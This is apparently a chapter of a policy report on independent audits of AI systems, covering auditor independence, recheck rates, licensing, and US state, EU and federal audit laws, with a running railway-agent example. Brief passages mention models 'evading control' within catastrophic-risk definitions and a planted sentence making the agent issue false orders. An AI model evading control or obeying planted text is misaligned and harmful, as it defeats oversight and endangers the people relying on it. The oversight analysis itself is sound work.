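New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

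The rules specify the calculation but don't set a pass mark. A tool that selected one group half as often as another would satisfy the law as long as the employer published the figures, though the employer might still be breaking other discrimination laws. The auditor can't be someone who helped develop or use the tool or who has a financial interest in its maker, but the employer or the maker can choose and pay the auditor.

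In 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues at Cornell University and other institutions reported that students who searched the websites of 391 employers had found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does so. An employer can avoid publishing an unflattering audit by concluding that a manager makes the real decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* concludes that the law's scope was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

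The city relied mainly on complaints and received only two in the first two years. Rejected candidates can hardly complain about software they don't know the employer used. New York's state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had checked 32 companies and found one violation, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The auditors' honesty hardly matters if most employers can avoid an audit and the authority seldom looks for those who do.

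### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The company chooses its auditor, but the auditor must not have provided it with related services in the previous 12 months, must not charge a fee that depends on the result, and must not audit the same company for more than ten years.

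The auditor gives an opinion on each of the platform's duties, and a single "negative" makes the overall opinion negative. Several platforms received a negative overall opinion in the first round of reports, published in late 2024. So auditors will at least sometimes report bad news about a company that chose and paid them, perhaps because the reports are public and the European Commission reads them. Many auditors are also large accounting firms that can afford to lose one client.

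The weak point of audits under the Digital Services Act is their criteria. The Act requires platforms to reduce "systemic risks" with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but it doesn't define how much reduction is enough. Auditors have often had to judge platforms against definitions and benchmarks that the platforms supplied. The same could happen under Article 15 of the AI Act, which is similarly vague.

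Follow-up is stronger than in New York. A platform that doesn't get a fully positive opinion has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. The Commission can also investigate independently. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023, before the first audits, and fined it €120 million two years later. But nobody has repeated a sample of the audits, as the engineers did in Gujarat, so there is no estimate of how often they are wrong.

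### Choosing and paying the auditor

The railway could appoint the auditor, which would remove the vendor's influence but create a different bias. Under the contract proposed earlier, the railway holds back 20% of the price until the system passes its tests, so it would gain financially from a harsh auditor. But its managers might want a lenient one if they had already announced an opening date.

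A regulator or industry body could instead draw the auditor at random from a list, as Gujarat's software does. The vendor could object to a candidate with ties to a competitor, but it would have to give reasons. Random assignment is harder to use with developers of the most capable models, because few organisations are qualified to audit them and a new team needs months to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the same auditor for several years when learning about the client is expensive.

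The vendor, the buyer, an industry levy, taxes or donations can fund an audit. The source matters less if the vendor can't choose the auditor or change the fee. A levy also spreads the cost among companies that benefit from one another's good reputation. If ten railways buy the same camera and one pays for a thorough audit, the other nine benefit without contributing. A fixed audit fee in the price of every camera would make them all contribute.

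An auditor that refuses payment, as METR does, avoids one conflict of interest but still depends on donors for its budget and on developers for access. A developer that can withdraw access at any time has much the same power over the auditor as a client that can hire another one. The contract should therefore specify how long access lasts and who can end it.

Rotation does little if the company chooses the replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, because each new auditor also needed clients. Three former chairs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change audit firms in 2002, but Congress required them to change only the partner in charge. Rotating individuals makes more sense for evaluators who work inside AI companies, because they may come to share their hosts' outlook. Replacing two members of a six-person team each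 year would bring in new people without losing most of the team's knowledge.

### Checking the auditors

Repeat tests are probably the most useful part of the Gujarat reform for AI, because a small number of them can discourage a lot of dishonesty. If an authority rechecks each report with 20% probability, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

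The penalty must also be large enough to outweigh the gain from a false report. Suppose a falsely lenient report is worth $100,000 to an auditor in future business. If the report has a 20% chance of being rechecked, and rechecks catch every false report, the penalty has to exceed $500,000. If rechecks catch only half of false reports, it has to exceed $1 million. Losing the right to audit could easily cost a large firm that much, but it would not deter a firm that was about to close.

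A recheck can be much smaller than the original test if it only has to detect gross errors. Suppose the auditor tests the camera on 3,000 obstacles and reports that its miss rate is within the permitted 0.3%, and a second examiner then stages 300 new obstacles. A camera that just met the limit would miss four or more of the new obstacles about 1% of the time, while one with a true miss rate of 2% would miss that many about 85% of the time. However, the recheck would rarely detect a true rate of 0.5%.

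Legal liability lets injured people recover money from a negligent auditor, as some of PIP's victims did. It also gives the auditor's insurer a reason to examine how the auditor conducts audits. But a cautious auditor may respond by promising less and adding exclusions to the report. Unlimited liability could also drive out small non-profits, which currently do much of the most thorough work on frontier models. The law could cap liability for honest mistakes but not for recklessness or fraud.

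A public supervisor can combine these functions by ordering rechecks, publishing the results and removing bad auditors. In November 2026 the PCAOB withdrew the registration of 97 firms, the largest such action in its history (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). But a supervisor needs protection from political pressure, because a government can weaken every audit the supervisor oversees by replacing its board and cutting its budget. The law requires the PCAOB to publish its inspection reports, which at least let outsiders notice that the latest figures looked odd. A supervisor of AI auditors should have the same duty.

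### Should AI auditors need a licence?

In most places, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues for making AI auditing a profession, mainly because customers have little evidence for judging which auditors are good. Common training, standards and codes of conduct could make the work more consistent, and a certificate would help customers identify competent auditors.

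The researchers interviewed 15 specialists, who broadly agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk. Few people have all three, so the specialists recommended mixed teams. They disagreed about how to apply these skills and who should award the certificates. The researchers also warn that certification is "not a silver bullet".

Certifying a person is different from accrediting an organisation, which means checking that it has suitable staff and procedures. Licensing is stricter than either because it bars anyone without a licence from doing the work. Groves and colleagues mention licensing as a possible safeguard, but they recommend a more flexible system of certificates in separate tracks, so that someone could qualify to assess medical software without also qualifying to assess social media.

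The strongest reason to license auditors is that they can lose the licence. Gujarat's rules included that threat and the state still received false reports, so licensing is valuable only if somebody checks the auditors' work. Licensing also limits the supply of auditors and raises prices, especially if the first licence holders help write the entry requirements.

California considered a milder measure in 2025. The bill, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors who carry out assessments under state law to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and meet basic transparency and ethical rules. At a hearing in July, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it as premature. According to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the hearing, the Chamber argued that there were no objective standards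 for judging an auditor's quality, and that a register without them would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The committee advanced the bill by 11 votes to 2.

The Chamber is right that customers may mistake registration for approval. A weak auditor could advertise itself as "registered with the State of California" without having passed any test of competence. But the state could reduce this risk by making each entry a list of facts, such as the auditor's clients, fees, methods and results when its audits are rechecked. Such a list would be useful even before standards exist, and might help the people writing them see which methods work. Waiting for complete standards also risks a long delay, since the European standards for AI have already missed their deadline.

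Both sides of this debate have money at stake. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, while audit firms gain customers whenever a government requires one. In September 2026, the White House and leading AI companies agreed on outside assessments. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), a Fortune article by the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that the agreement doesn't define who may carry them out or what independence requires. Avani Desai called for minimum qualifications and independent quality reviews. The criticism is sound, and the article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, but limiting the work to accredited firms would also protect Schellman from cheaper competitors. Lawmakers should therefore be most sceptical when an audit firm recommends a credential it already holds.

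### How many auditors are there, and what do they cost?

Nobody has counted the people qualified to audit AI, partly because there is no agreed qualification. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 UK companies offer goods or services for AI assurance, about 80 of which specialise in it. If each specialist firm had ten people who could lead or carry out an audit, the UK would have about 800. That total is a guess, and many of those people may have reviewed only policies and documents.

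Far fewer people have examined a frontier developer from the inside. METR and Apollo Research have each assembled a team of six for a single company. If the four organisations in OpenAI's programme had 30 suitable people each, there would be 120. An audit that occupied six people for four months would take two person-years, so those 120 people could complete about 60 audits a year if they did nothing else. That would be enough for the small number of companies at the frontier, but not for every company that builds a product on a frontier model.

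An audit of the camera's vendor should cost far less than the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for auditing a frontier developer. Four specialists charging $8,000 a week each would cost $96,000 for three weeks, which is close to the Pentagon's estimate of what outside CMMC certification costs a small company over three years. The railway would also have to pay for staging obstacles, which could easily cost more than the auditors' fees.

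If ten railways split the $96,000 equally, each would pay $9,600. They could also set aside a further 20% to pay a different team to repeat part of the work without notice. A single railway buying a camera made specially for it would have to pay the whole cost. It might save money by hiring the auditor for fewer days, but it should keep the repeat test, because the auditor will probably take more care if somebody else may check the results.

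## Which laws require audits, and how can they be enforced?

The railway would have to arrange these audits itself, because hardly any laws require them. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that makes the largest AI developers hire outside auditors, and that requirement doesn't start until 2028. It will probably apply to the developer of the language model inside the agent, but it won't apply to the company that built the agent or to the camera's vendor, whose classifier is far too small.

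### What Illinois requires

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, became law in July 2026. It requires large frontier developers to undergo audits. These are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each of these developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the developer decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, the developer must also hire an independent auditor every year.

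The developer chooses and pays the auditor, who needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but the auditor still hopes to win next year's contract, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

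The developer must give the auditor all the materials the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may make the auditor read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews, so an auditor who wants to question engineers should put that in the contract.

The signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The report will disclose who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and what kinds of evidence they saw.

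Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency-management agency, which administers the Act. Even if officials ask to see the report, the developer may show them a redacted version. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) correctly describes the disclosure rule in the final text. A client summary by the law firm Cooley mentions only "the audit report" when describing this rule, which could leave readers thinking that the state sees the full report.

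Two years earlier, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, *SB 1047*. It would have required annual audits from 2026 and given the attorney general the unredacted audit reports on request, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

An Illinois developer may redact trade secrets, information that other laws protect, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It may not redact information just because it is embarrassing, but the Act does not assign anyone to compare the redacted report with the original.

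### Criteria that the developer writes

The Act's text limits the audit to one section, although both law firms describe it as covering the whole Act. That section requires developers to follow their framework, publish a report on each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents is in another section, so the auditor needn't check whether the developer met it unless the developer's own framework repeats the deadline.

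The Act sets no robustness threshold. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that at most 1% of the attacks in a named test will succeed, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". If 2% of the attacks succeed against each model, only the first developer has broken its promise. Developers therefore have a legal reason to keep their frameworks vague.

The Act discourages this slightly, since a developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. Letting developers write the criteria is also defensible, because nobody yet knows what attack success rate is acceptable for a frontier model, and a legislature's guess might be useless within a year. But auditors then check whether a company keeps its own promises, so a company can pass by promising little.

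The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control. If the railway's agent mistakenly marked a cracked rail as repaired and a train derailed, the accident wouldn't count, however many people died.

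### California and Virginia

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require audits. AB 1405, which the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed as premature, became law on 9 September 2026. The final text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term covers only audits that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law, although the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the law as a ban on any unregistered AI audit. A red team that tried to hijack the railway's agent would probably not have to register.

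Registered auditors may not examine their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who worked for the client on the same subject in the past 12 months, and nobody on the team may seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client until 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can apparently start negotiating for a job as soon as the audit ends.

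The auditor's report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access. This information would help a buyer a great deal, but the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Newsom signed SB 813 on the same day. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers are not required to hire. An IVO must have expertise in assessing AI risks and be free of its clients' control. It may charge market rates but not a fee that depends on the result, and each year it must report on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

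The bill was much weaker by the time it was enacted. *SB 813*, the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version, describes a state commission that would have set a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard", with criteria for robustness. The enacted law contains neither standard and creates no commission, although the summary GovBuddy prints above the text still describes one.

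Virginia has only commissioned a study. *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) directed a legislative commission to examine whether the state should develop a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) and whether to license them, and to report by 1 November 2026. *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) provides $25,000 for the work, enough to pay one audit specialist for about three weeks at the $8,000 a week assumed earlier.

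### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

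Signatories to the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be acceptably safe. It may also skip it if it searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator, but then it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because so few people are able to examine a frontier model, a company could often use this second exception honestly.

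As in Illinois, each provider largely decides what level of risk is acceptable, but the Commission can disagree. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. Because those experts would work for the regulator, they would avoid the main conflict of interest in the Illinois audits.

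### Promises and bills in Washington

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for AI companies to monitor their risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. According to Desai, the company's own teams are supposed to deal with any problems, and an independent committee of its board oversees the findings and the response. The accord doesn't specify how to handle an assessor's conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

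Congress hasn't passed any of the bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would have required independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It was part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft the two had released seven weeks earlier (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The draft would also have introduced licences for independent verification organisations (IVOs) (Digital Policy Alert, *United States of America*, 2026).

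Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison covers only the main features of the bills, which may still change.

| Measure | Duty | Criteria | Examiner | Publication | Sanction |
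|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit of large frontier developers from 2028 | One section of the Act, including the developer's own framework | Chosen and paid by the developer | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | None for developers | Criteria for auditors due by 2028 | A designated IVO, if the developer wants one | IVO reports on its methods to the legislature | IVO can lose its designation |
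| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Widely recognised standards, where they exist | A registered auditor | The auditor's details, not its audits | Removal from the registry |
| Virginia HB 797 | A study | – | – | Report to legislators | – |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Outside evaluation by signatories, with exceptions | Largely the provider's own risk limits | A qualified independent evaluator; the Commission can also evaluate | Summaries, where needed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction of sales |
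| White House accord | Outside assessment of controls | The company's controls | Undefined | – | Board committee oversees the response |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits (July version) | No binding federal safety standards (revised version) | Independent auditor (July version) | Transparency reports (July version) | Government can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release of an advanced model | – | Government | – | No release without approval |
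| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators inside AI companies | – | Government | – | Blocked models, limits on capability growth, liability |

Some countries regulate AI systems by how they are used rather than by the size of their developer. Cooley describes a Vietnamese law that requires conformity assessments, audits and independent testing for high-risk AI systems before deployment and after significant changes. Such a law could cover a small company that sells railway cameras. None of the American measures in the table would require that company to have an audit.

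### After a bad audit

Suppose a frontier developer promises in its framework that two managers will approve every request to read the weights, but an auditor finds that engineers routinely skip the second approval.

In Illinois, the auditor would report a material deviation and recommend a remedy, and the developer would have 30 days to publish the redacted report. The attorney general could then sue, because the Act penalises a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. However, the developer doesn't have to adopt the recommendation or even respond to it, so it could carry on as before until the next audit a year later. In the EU, a large online platform has to explain within a month what it will do about its auditor's advice.

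A Californian auditor would give the client a list of deficiencies and suitable remedies. Neither of them would have to tell the state.

In Europe, signatories of the code give the Commission's AI Office a file that includes, where confidentiality allows, outside evaluators' reports. The Commission could then ask for more documents, evaluate the model itself, order changes or restrict sales. Of the laws in the table that are now in force, this is the only one under which a bad result could keep a model off the market, but a failed evaluation doesn't trigger any of these steps unless the Commission decides to act.

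### Fines and revenue

The maximum fines in Illinois are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company only just large enough to be covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, those are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. They are trivial for the largest developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, the company takes in $3 million about every 23 minutes.

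The fines make it cheaper to hire an auditor than to keep refusing. If a court counted each missed annual audit as one violation, a developer that skipped five would owe up to $13 million. Five audits at the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels might cost as little as $5 million.

Following the framework can cost much more than auditing it, though. If a promised safety test would delay a profitable release by a month, a developer that cared only about money would skip the test and pay the fine. The European maximum fine, 3% of yearly revenue, is large enough to change that decision. If Anthropic's revenue were $17 billion every quarter, the maximum would be about $2 billion, nearly 700 times the highest fine in Illinois.

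### Misleading statements

Audits may be more useful for exposing false statements than for leading to fines. The Illinois act forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their frameworks. It excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Without an audit, a chief executive who said the company restricted access to its model weights could later claim not to have known what the engineers were doing. After receiving an audit report that describes missing access approvals, the executive could hardly repeat the statement in good faith. The prohibition on false statements is also in the section that the auditor examines, so the auditor should compare the company's public statements with the evidence.

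Redaction is again the weakness. If the developer removed the passage on missing approvals, citing cybersecurity risk, the attorney general might never learn that the public statement was false. Officials might obtain the full text through the court during a lawsuit, but the attorney general would first need a reason to sue. The Act's drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain full reports this way, because they exempted any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests.

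### Blocking a release

A power to stop a release threatens a developer far more than a $3 million fine does. Illinois has a filing requirement that resembles such a power, but the state can't refuse a filing because of a bad audit. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

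Under the federal bills, officials could block a dangerous model, but they would have to assess it first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that would make release depend on an assessment by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. It warns that this requirement can be enforced only as far as the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. If the agency falls behind, it has to delay harmless models or let dangerous ones be released.

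The number of staff needed may be manageable. If five developers each released six important models a year, and each assessment occupied a team of six for eight weeks, the agency would need about five teams, or 30 specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a private audit market built from scratch. But the agency would find it hard to hire these specialists, because the same companies want them and probably pay much more.

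Blocking a release also does nothing about a model that the developer uses only internally. Illinois requires large frontier developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developers make these assessments themselves, but officials would at least learn about such risks before customers could use the model.

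### Who can punish the auditor?

Illinois requires audits but provides no way to discipline a bad auditor. Its penalties for violating the audit rules apply only to developers. An audit firm that signed a false report might be sued for fraud or negligence under other laws, but the Illinois law wouldn't stop it from auditing other developers.

California can discipline auditors but doesn't require audits. The agency can remove a registered auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to fix the violation, and can refer the case to the attorney general. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending the designation of independent verification organizations (IVOs), taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity. Accountants answer mainly to the state's Board of Accountancy.

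The registry relies on complaints, as New York's hiring law did. A client is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient, and outsiders won't normally see the report. The best source of complaints is therefore the auditor's own staff. AB 1405 forbids auditors from preventing employees from reporting misconduct or punishing them for it. It also requires auditors to keep the evidence for their findings for ten years, so an investigator could examine it.

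The two states' laws would work better together. Illinois could accept only auditors in good standing on California's registry, for example, which would make removal from the registry a serious penalty. But Illinois audits start in January 2028, and the registry may not open until January 2029.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what an auditor missed or a developer redacted. Illinois protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A separate amendment to the state's general whistleblower law protects any employee who discloses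 a violation in good faith, so a software engineer outside the safety team has some protection.

Unlike the False Claims Act, the Illinois act does not offer whistleblowers a reward. Even if it paid them 15% of the maximum fine for a first violation, they would receive $150,000, which is not much for someone who may never work for a frontier developer again.

### Liability and safe harbours

Private individuals can't sue under the Illinois act, but they keep their other rights. Someone injured by a developer's carelessness could still sue for negligence, and the audit might then become evidence. Cooley warns clients that an audit report could give regulators a "roadmap" to weaknesses and could turn up in litigation. It advises them to consider what might be protected by legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential.

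A developer who knows that a jury may read the audit report has a strong reason to fix the problems the auditor finds, but also a reason to steer the auditor away from the worst ones.

Under SB 813, in a Californian lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury can count the audit in a developer's favour and still hold the developer liable, perhaps because the fault lay outside the audit's scope or because the developer ignored the findings. An earlier version of the bill might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

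This kind of protection is called a safe harbour. Its supporters argue that developers need a reason to volunteer for an expensive and possibly embarrassing audit. But a safe harbour also makes a favourable report more valuable, and a lenient auditor more attractive. If the auditor missed a fault, the victims would suffer the harm. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, would give a developer's other duties consequences. It adds that the blueprint states this only as a principle, and somebody still has to turn it into a workable legal standard.

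California's rule seems a reasonable compromise. A legislature that wanted to offer developers more could exempt them from punitive damages if they promptly fixed every fault their auditor found, but still require them to compensate victims in full. Developers would then gain nothing from an auditor who found no faults, unless the law also rewarded clean reports.

### Insurance

An insurer that covers damage from an AI system loses money if it accepts a misleading audit, so it has more reason than a developer to insist on a good one. Some auditors and insurers already work together. Desai describes a joint offering by the American accountants' institute and AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. It combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own certificate, which involves technical tests of the agent, repeated every three months.

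The state laws enacted in 2026 don't require AI developers to carry insurance, and for the worst risks, insurance probably wouldn't add much incentive to get audited. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year. If an audit convinced an insurer that the chance was half that, a fully insured developer could save $500,000 a year in premiums, enough to pay for a basic audit. But an insurer probably wouldn't offer $1 billion of coverage for a risk with no claims history. If it capped the policy at $100 million, the saving would fall to $50,000.

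Insurance is better suited to common, limited losses, such as those from an agent sending crews to the wrong place. An insurer that covered a hundred such agents would soon learn which kinds of audit predicted fewer claims, and nobody has that evidence yet.

### Are audit laws premature?

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024) that proposals to audit AI often overlook what auditors and regulators can do. Auditors have no agreed standards to apply, and governments lack the technical staff to judge their work. The Illinois act is open to both criticisms. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written generally accepted standards for auditing a frontier developer's safety, and an emergency-management agency will review the results.

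Latham & Watkins also expect the Act's requirements to make qualified auditors scarce at first, and advise developers to look for candidates now.

California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so they may come too late for anyone planning the first audits. Illinois's framework requirement starts the same day, which means that an auditor hired early in 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. However, most large frontier developers should have some record by then, because California has required them to publish frameworks since January 2026.

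The objection is much weaker against the audit Illinois requires than against audits that try to judge whether a model is safe. An auditor doesn't need a settled science of AI safety to discover that a company didn't run a test it had promised. The lack of a threshold makes the Illinois audit less informative but more feasible. Its reports may also show which promises are specific enough to check.

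Illinois has partly solved the problem of funding regulators by charging developers the cost of running the Act. California's registry charges fees to auditors, many of which will be small organisations. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If the final version cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors split that equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which a non-profit that refuses payment from developers could struggle to afford.

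### Conflicting state rules and federal pre-emption

The differences between state laws are small so far, although developers often complain that they will have to follow fifty different sets of rules. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a serious incident, while Illinois and New York give it 72 hours, so a developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks a developer that already complies with the California and New York laws will need only modest adjustments to comply with most of the Illinois act.

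Audits could become a more serious source of duplication. If ten states each required a separate annual audit of the same five developers, auditors would have to complete 50 audits a year. By the rough estimate in the previous section, everyone who currently does this work could complete about 60 a year, so they would spend most of their time repeating audits of the same companies for different states.

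States can avoid this by accepting each other's audits. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept existing reports where practicable, if they meet its requirements. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule instead of its own, but only if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule and then broke it would be violating Illinois law. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't define what makes an assessor independent.

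Congress could also override (pre-empt) the state laws. The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that its pre-emption would make it do more harm than good as written.

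There is a good case for a single federal audit, because a model sold in Chicago is the same as one sold in Los Angeles and competent auditors are scarce. But the federal audit must be at least as strict as the one it replaces. If Congress overrode the Illinois act before settling the details of a federal audit, the country could go years without a compulsory audit. The three bills that Transformer compared in December avoid this risk because they would not override stronger state laws.

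Federal supporters of private auditing want something different from Illinois's yearly compliance check. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, praises the FRONTIER Act and calls for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers would have to be made accountable before they compete, or the market would reward lenient ones.

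### False reassurance

The Illinois audit could establish only that a developer followed its own plan for preventing catastrophes. It might not cover how often a planted sentence makes the model issue a false order. But a developer that passes will probably advertise it, and many customers will take "independently audited" to mean "safe". The railway might choose the language model for its agent on this basis.

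The published report must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of evidence used, which would help anyone who reads it carefully, but busy readers will read the developer's summary instead. Illinois forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework. An advertisement implying that the model is robust in everyday use might fall outside that rule, in which case only general consumer-protection law would apply.

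Without even a limited audit, a buyer usually has only the developer's word, which can be just as reassuring but has even less evidence behind it. The railway should at least be able to learn from the Illinois report whether a company did what it said it would do about its most serious risks. It still needs the tests in its own contract for everything else, including the cracked rail.
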